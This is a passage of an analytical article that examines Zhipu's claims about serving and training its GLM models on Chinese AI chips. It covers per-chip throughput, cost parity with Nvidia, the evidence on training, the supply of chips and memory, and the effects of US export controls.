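Zhipu reports that the finished system performed three times as well as its first version on the same hardware. That gain is less impressive if the first version ran poorly. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) tracked another large Chinese model after its release. Throughput tripled in less than a week on Nvidia's B300. On AMD's MI355X, where the model was barely usable at first, throughput rose more than a hundredfold in 26 days. A threefold gain is therefore ordinary for a new model, and it doesn't show how the chips compare with Nvidia's.

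### What the traffic implies per chip

Over six days, 66.2 trillion tokens is an average of about 128 million tokens a second. Spread over 100,000 chips, that is about 1,280 tokens per second per chip.

This rate includes prompts and cached tokens, as Moore Threads' headline rate for the S5000 did, so it is higher than the speed at which a chip generates text. BigGo Finance's *Mystery 'Ox Alpha' Model That Took Silicon Valley by Storm* (2026) reported over 340 million OpenRouter requests that week, or up to 68,000 tokens per request. Most of those must be prompt tokens. If the average answer had been 1,000 tokens, each chip would have generated only about 19 tokens a second.

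The inputs are uncertain too. If the test used 50,000 chips instead of 100,000, the average doubles to about 2,550 tokens per second per chip. LatePost's figure of over 50 trillion tokens in five days gives at least 1,160 on 100,000 chips, close to the first result. *“牛来”模型被智谱认领！价格大跳水，10万张国产芯片承载* (马, 2026) first gives 62 trillion tokens as the traffic of a single day, which would imply about 7,200, but later gives it as the total for the test, which fits the other reports.

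In a post on X that 龙 quotes, the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis described 100 trillion tokens a day of free traffic, all on Chinese chips. That number matches the capacity OpenCode had announced, but measured traffic averaged about 11 trillion tokens a day.

An outside estimate suggests the announced capacity was at least possible. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that 16,000 Ascend chips could realistically process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model of similar size. At that rate, 100,000 chips could process roughly 70 to 105 trillion, and 10,000 to 16,000 could have handled the average load of the Ox Alpha test. An operator needs spare chips for peak hours, but if Zhipu really had 100,000 in service, most of their capacity went unused during the test.

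### The claim of cost parity

Zhipu's most ambitious claim is that the system reached "hardware efficiency and per-token cost comparable to mainstream NVIDIA GPUs". It did not name the chips it used or the Nvidia GPUs it compared them with. "Mainstream" could mean the H100 of 2022, the H20 or the B300. Zhipu also published no figures for power consumption or utilization (the share of a chip's capacity in use), and no test of both systems under the same load. SemiAnalysis repeated the claim on X and called it a test of Nvidia's software advantage, but added no measurements.

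The cost of a token is the hourly cost of the hardware and power divided by the number of tokens produced in that hour. A Chinese chip with a third of the speed of an Nvidia chip can therefore match its cost per token if it costs a third as much to own and run, which makes the claim of cost parity more plausible. The chips must also be kept busy, because they cost almost as much when idle. If the Ox Alpha cluster ran at about 11% of its announced capacity, its real cost per token that week was several times what it would have been at full load.

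A supplier can also cut its cost per token by making users wait longer. When SemiAnalysis tested GLM-5.3 on AMD's MI355X, raising the speed for each user reduced throughput from 17,397 to 4,424 tokens per second per chip and increased the cost per million tokens from $0.024 to $0.094. In *What GLM-5.3 Flash running on Chinese hardware actually means*, Alderson finds that Zhipu's service is noticeably slower than those of Western companies serving the same weights.

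The model's low price does not settle the question. Outside China, Zhipu charges $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, about a fortieth of the price of Claude Opus 4.8. Much of that gap comes from the model's small number of active parameters, its compact cache and the two companies' different margins. Zhipu also had a commercial reason to charge little, because it could win customers from DeepSeek, which had just more than doubled the output price of V4-Flash. LatePost reported that V4-Flash's usage on OpenCode then fell by half. Zhipu halved its prices for the first two weeks. It was already running at a heavy loss, so the price may not cover its costs.

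### Ascend and Nvidia hardware

Most outside analysts assume that Zhipu used Huawei chips, because Huawei is the most likely supplier at this scale. Published specifications and estimates roughly show the gap. Arithmetic speed is in quadrillions of operations per second, and speeds are comparable only between number formats of the same size.

| Chip | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Peak arithmetic |
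|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | about 1.6 (INT8) |
| Ascend 950PR | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 1 (FP8), 2 (FP4) |
| Ascend 950DT | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 1 (FP8), 2 (FP4) |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | about 2 (FP8) |
| Nvidia B300 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 13.5 (FP4) |
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | about 35 (FP4) |

The 950DT has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100, a chip from 2022, but slightly more bandwidth. This is why Chinese chips do better at decode than at prefill or training. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the two offer equal bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. Epoch AI expects the gap to be wider in practice because Nvidia's software makes fuller use of its chips.

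Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that a GB300, the version of the B300 in Nvidia's large rack systems, delivers 2.9 to 3.3 times the inference throughput of a 950DT. At half the GB300's price, a 950DT would have a chip cost per token about 45% to 65% higher. Parity is easier to reach against older Nvidia hardware. DeepSeek's researchers put the 910C at 60% of an H100's inference performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100*. A 910C at 60% of the H100's price would therefore match it on chip cost per token.

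Higher power use could cancel that advantage. Alderson compares the 910C, which draws about 600 watts, with Nvidia's new Rubin, which draws about 2,000. On paper, Rubin delivers two to three times as much arithmetic and bandwidth per watt. Alderson estimates, by judgement rather than measurement, that Rubin actually produces about five times as many tokens per watt, because chips with less memory serve fewer users at once, Huawei's software is less mature, and using more chips requires more networking and cooling. Alderson may overstate the effect of memory, since he lists 96 gigabytes for the 910C, while Epoch AI and Tech Buzz China list 128.

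Still, the estimate helps show what cost parity would require. Alderson assumes electricity is 10% to 20% of the cost of running a GPU cluster. If a given number of tokens costs $100 on Nvidia chips, including $10 for electricity, Chinese chips using five times the energy at the same tariff would need $50 of electricity. The Chinese hardware would then have to cost $50 instead of $90. If electricity is $20 of the $100, electricity alone would cost $100 on the Chinese chips, and parity would be impossible without cheaper electricity.

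Tech Buzz China and Cunningham are less pessimistic about the newest chips, estimating that a 950DT uses about as much energy per token as a GB300. They estimate that a 910C uses about three times as much as a 950DT. Zhipu's claim is therefore plausible if the company was comparing recent Chinese chips with an H100 or H20, but doubtful if it was comparing 910Cs with Nvidia's current chips.

Independent testing of Huawei's chips has begun, though not on Zhipu's cluster. Shan and colleagues wrote in June that they had performance figures for DeepSeek's V4 on Huawei hardware and planned to compare that hardware with Nvidia's H200 and B200 using the same benchmark software. In October SemiAnalysis published *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, which included small-scale tests of the Ascend 950PR. Outsiders can already collect the Nvidia figures needed for a check on Zhipu by running the open weights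 of GLM-5.3-Flash on Nvidia GPUs. Zhipu would have to supply the chip model, its price and power draw, and the throughput at a stated response speed.

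## Training on Chinese chips and the supply of them

When Zhipu announced that Chinese chips had served GLM-5.3-Flash, it did not name the chips that had trained the model. Training is harder than serving, partly because it takes much more memory. Besides the weights, the chips must hold a gradient for each weight (the size and direction of its next correction) and running averages of earlier gradients. A common training setup uses about 16 bytes per parameter, so a model with GLM-5's 744 billion parameters needs about 12 terabytes, 16 times the size of its 8-bit weights.

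The chips must also communicate constantly. They combine their gradients at every step, and in each mixture-of-experts layer they send each token to the chips that hold its experts and back. Zhipu reduced GLM-5 to 80 layers to limit this traffic, according to the *GLM-5* technical report.

Rounding errors are also more dangerous in training than in inference, because they enter the weights and affect every later step rather than a single answer. A faulty kernel can ruin a training run after weeks of apparently normal progress.

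Failures also become more frequent as the number of chips grows. If each chip fails once in five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 has a failure about every four and a half hours. Engineers save the state of the run at intervals and restart from the last copy. If each failure wastes half an hour, the cluster loses about 11% of its time. In a training run, crashes like those Yu saw on one Ascend server would stop the whole cluster.

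### GLM-Image

Zhipu's clearest claim about training concerns GLM-Image, an image generator released in January 2026. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Debuts First Major Model Trained Fully on Huawei’s AI Chip* (2026), the company said it had trained the model entirely on Huawei's Atlas 800T A2 servers with MindSpore, Huawei's software framework for building and training models. In GLM-Image, a language model with 9 billion parameters plans the picture as a sequence of tokens, and a decoder with 7 billion parameters turns the plan into an image.

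At 16 bytes per parameter, training the larger part of GLM-Image takes about 144 gigabytes of memory, which fits in one server with 512 gigabytes. Each server can then train its own copy and exchange only gradients with the others. A single copy of GLM-5, Zhipu's flagship, would need at least two dozen such servers, so success with GLM-Image is weak evidence that Zhipu could train GLM-5 in the same way.

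Zhipu did not disclose how many chips it used or how long the training took. According to its model card, the language part started from the weights of GLM-4-9B-0414, an earlier text model. Unless Zhipu trained that model on Ascend too, the claim that training ran entirely on Ascend covers only the work of turning the text model into an image generator.

eWeek called GLM-Image China's first fully domestically trained AI model, but Huawei had already described training a much larger one, the 718-billion-parameter Pangu Ultra MoE, on about 6,000 Ascend processors in 2025.

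### The claim that 100,000 Ascend chips trained GLM-5

Many articles state that Zhipu trained GLM-5 on 100,000 Ascend 910B chips. Zhipu's announcement of 11 February 2026 described deploying the model on Chinese chips, but not training it on them. Reuters, summarizing a company statement, described the model as "developed using domestically manufactured chips for inference", which could be mistaken for a claim about training if a reader overlooks "for inference".

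Digital Applied (2026) wrote on the day of release that Zhipu had confirmed support for inference on Ascend. Five days later Machine Herald (2026), a machine-written news site, traced the training claim to Digital Applied and another site, WinBuzzer, and noted that nobody had independently verified it. An article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, also titled *GLM-5*, attributed the claim to Reuters but said Zhipu had not confirmed it.

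The figure of 100,000 appeared on 22 February in another article titled *GLM-5*, on the website Intelligibberish, which gave no source for it. An earlier source may exist. The article also gives the model's active parameter count as 44 billion instead of 40 billion.

The technical report gives little support to the training claim, because its chapter on Chinese chips covers only inference. It says that DeepSeek chose its number of attention heads to suit Nvidia's H800, and that this number was wrong for other hardware. To serve the model on other chips, Zhipu cut the number of heads by a third. This reduced the arithmetic in decode and left the training arithmetic unchanged.

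The software is another reason for doubt. According to Machine Herald, GLM-5's reinforcement learning system, which trains the model on the results of its own attempts at tasks, uses Megatron-LM, Nvidia's PyTorch-based training library. Huawei has adapted Megatron-LM to its Ascend chips, so its use does not rule out Chinese chips, but it conflicts with the claim that Zhipu trained the model entirely with MindSpore.

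A rough calculation can test whether 100,000 chips is a sensible number. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. GLM-5 has 40 billion active parameters, and Zhipu trained its base model on 28.5 trillion tokens, so training took about 6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion, or 6.8 × 10²⁴, operations. The estimates below assume that every chip achieves 30% of its peak BF16 speed, the share Huawei reported for Pangu Ultra MoE.

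| Cluster | Assumed peak per chip (quadrillion operations a second) | Time to train GLM-5's base |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 Ascend 910B | 0.4 | 1 week |
| 10,000 Ascend 910B | 0.4 | 9 weeks |
| 10,000 Ascend 910C | 0.8 | 5 weeks |
| 750 Nvidia H100 | 1 | 50 weeks |

A cluster of 100,000 chips would have finished training GLM-5 in about a week if Zhipu could have kept the chips synchronized, and 10,000 would have been enough. Chinese chips could therefore have trained the model, but the only support for the claim that they did is a set of articles that cite one another. Zhipu has established that GLM-5 runs on Chinese chips, but the hardware used to train it remains unconfirmed.

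### GLM-5.2 and its successors

In the South Korean outlet DigitalToday, Hong reported that Zhipu said it had trained GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, using only Ascend accelerators and no Nvidia hardware. Hong relied on the cryptocurrency news site Decrypt and cited no Zhipu document.

A day before Decrypt's article, Shen (2026) wrote in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* that no top Chinese model was known to have been pre-trained on Chinese chips. Pre-training is the first and most demanding stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and perform tasks, using much less computation.

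Both accounts could be right. GLM-5.2 has the same 744 billion parameters as GLM-5, and Zhipu may have built it by training the existing base further. If so, Zhipu could have done all the new work on Ascend chips without repeating the pre-training. The claim about GLM-5.2 is more credible than the one about GLM-5, but it is still second-hand, and it is unclear which training stages it covers.

Even less is public about GLM-5.4, which Zhipu added to its coding subscription on 23 November. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) noted that the company had not yet published a full technical introduction, and does not mention training chips. The model uses a Loop Transformer, a design that passes data through the same layers more than once. This does more computation with each stored weight, which could suit chips with limited memory.

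Zhipu's management expected to release GLM-5.5 in December with about 3 trillion parameters, according to *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出* (吕, 2026). That is four times the size of the current base. If active parameters also quadruple and the amount of training text stays the same, pre-training would take more than four months on 10,000 Ascend 910Cs.

According to insiders cited in KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the new US limits on renting chips abroad could delay it until early 2027 or later. If so, Zhipu still depends on foreign computing for some of its development. The article also cites American developers' measures against distillation (training one model on another's answers), so chips may not be the only cause.

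### Other Chinese laboratories

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site. The sources blamed unstable hardware, slow links between chips and weaker software. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Ascend for inference.

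Other companies have since announced successes in training models on Chinese chips, according to the Global Times article *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026). The delivery company Meituan completed the full training of LongCat-2.0 in June 2026 on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese accelerators. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had pre-trained its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips.

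China Telecom has provided the most detail. In December it released Xing4.1-Preview, a mixture-of-experts model with 285 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active. It reportedly trained the model from start to finish on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs with MindSpore. Its engineers changed the model's design to suit Ascend, which is strong in overall arithmetic but weaker in vector operations, and raised training throughput by 15% to 30%. In late November the company streamed live status data from more than 8,000 Ascend cards for three days.

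Such a stream is better evidence than a press release, although outsiders cannot tell from it how good the model is or what the run cost. Xing4.1-Preview has less than half of GLM-5's active parameters. Together these cases make large training runs on Chinese chips credible in 2026, but they do not show that Zhipu carried one out.

### A gigawatt data centre

In July 2026 Zhipu completed a one-gigawatt-class data centre that uses only Chinese AI chips, according to TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Zhipu plans to train and develop its most advanced models there. The company also operates several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each.

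Only part of the site was running in July, and TechNode doesn't report how large that part was or which companies made the chips. The site's one-gigawatt power supply could run about 670,000 Ascend 910Cs if each needed 1,500 watts, with 600 for the chip itself and the rest for servers, networking and cooling.

That would be a third of the AI accelerators shipped to data centres in China in the first half of 2026, which Chi and Xu put at about 2.008 million. Zhipu is therefore unlikely to have filled the site by July. But a small part of the site would be enough to train a model, because 10,000 Ascend 910Cs need only 15 megawatts at the same power per chip.

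### The supply of chips and memory

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. The market research firm IDC later counted about 812,000 Huawei AI cards shipped in China in 2025, according to Reuters. The gap may be partly because IDC counted weaker cards and Huawei used up processors that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made earlier.

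IDC put Chinese suppliers' share of the 2025 market, roughly 4 million cards, at about 41%. Chi and Xu report that the share kept rising in 2026 but give no percentage.

Some of these chips were designed in China but contain foreign parts. The research firm TechInsights took apart samples of the Ascend 910C in 2025 and found processors from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei can use such parts only while its stocks last, or if it gets around the US controls.

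Memory may be the tighter limit. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). An Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile could supply about 1.6 million 910Cs. For 2026, SemiAnalysis expected Chinese-made HBM to be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 chips of the 910C class.

Zhipu's plans look very large relative to that forecast. If the 100,000 chips behind GLM-5.3-Flash were all 910C packages, they would take up 33% to 40% of a year's domestic HBM. A full gigawatt site would need more than two years' supply. The forecast may be too low, because SemiAnalysis made it shortly before Huawei announced memory of its own design for the Ascend 950 series. Chinese companies can also still draw on the remaining stockpile.

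Zhipu reported a computing shortage to its shareholders, which is consistent with this scarcity. The Hugging Face article *GLM-5* reported that Zhipu raised the price of its coding subscription by 30% in the week GLM-5 came out. The shortage may have eased by November, since Zhipu gave many subscribers a 50% larger allowance for GLM-5.4, but the new model may simply be cheaper to run.

### Whether the controls worked

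Some analysts conclude that the controls sped up the replacement of American chips and failed to stop China from developing capable models. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs the Cutting-Edge Technology Research Institute in Beijing, told Chi and Xu that recent models show Chinese chips can now handle large-scale training.

The sales figures support the first half of this view. According to the think tank Brookings, Nvidia earned $12 billion to $15 billion from H20 sales to Chinese customers in 2024. Washington then restricted the chip, which left a large market open to Chinese suppliers. These suppliers also have evidence that their chips can earn money. In December 2026 DeepSeek released operating data from its Ascend servers, and Chi and Xu report revenue of about 118 yuan ($17.60) per card per hour at off-peak prices, before costs.

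As for capable models, GLM-5.2 scored 74.4 on FrontierSWE, a test of long software projects, against 75.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, according to Hong.

A strong Chinese model is evidence that Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's only if it was trained on Chinese chips. KIberblick cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were crucial to the development of Kimi K3, a leading model from the Beijing company Moonshot. US policy was also not the only factor, since the Chinese government was promoting domestic chips and discouraging purchases of Nvidia's H20. Nobody can observe how fast Chinese chipmakers would have grown without the US controls.

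Other analysts stress that the controls still limit how much computing power China has and how efficiently it works. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reported that Wei Sun of Counterpoint Research said in November 2026 that the curbs were delaying Chinese models. Tencent had just announced a delay to its next model, and Alibaba expected its cloud business to grow more slowly until 2028. In December, Yan Junjie, the founder of the Chinese developer MiniMax, gave his company's new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and blamed limited computing power.

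Kyle Chan argued in written testimony to the House select committee on China that scarcity pushes Chinese laboratories towards distillation and number formats with fewer bits. This helps explain how they produce strong models with less computing, the main fact that Sun's account must fit. The gap also widens on harder work. On SWE-Marathon, a test of very long and difficult tasks, Hong gives scores of 13 for GLM-5.2 and 26 for Claude Opus 4.8.

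However, shortages alone do not prove that the controls are to blame. Demand for AI has strained the supply of chips and memory worldwide, and a founder with a disappointing model has reason to blame the hardware. The report that the November 2026 rule delayed GLM-5.5 is more specific, but it relies on unnamed insiders.

Gary Ng, an economist at the bank Natixis, accepts parts of both views. He told Shen that Chinese laboratories may develop more slowly and less efficiently than American ones, while China builds a complete domestic supply chain that few countries have. Much depends on how fast Nvidia advances in the meantime.

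*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the 16-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took about 3.3 years to double. At those rates, a supplier that stays three years behind Nvidia has chips with less than a quarter of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's best, but more than half the memory bandwidth. This lag therefore slows training and prefill much more than decode.

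The size of the handicap also depends on US policy. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that recent changes to the controls could shrink the performance gap between restricted and unrestricted Nvidia chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. Zhipu would gain little from this while it remains on the Entity List.
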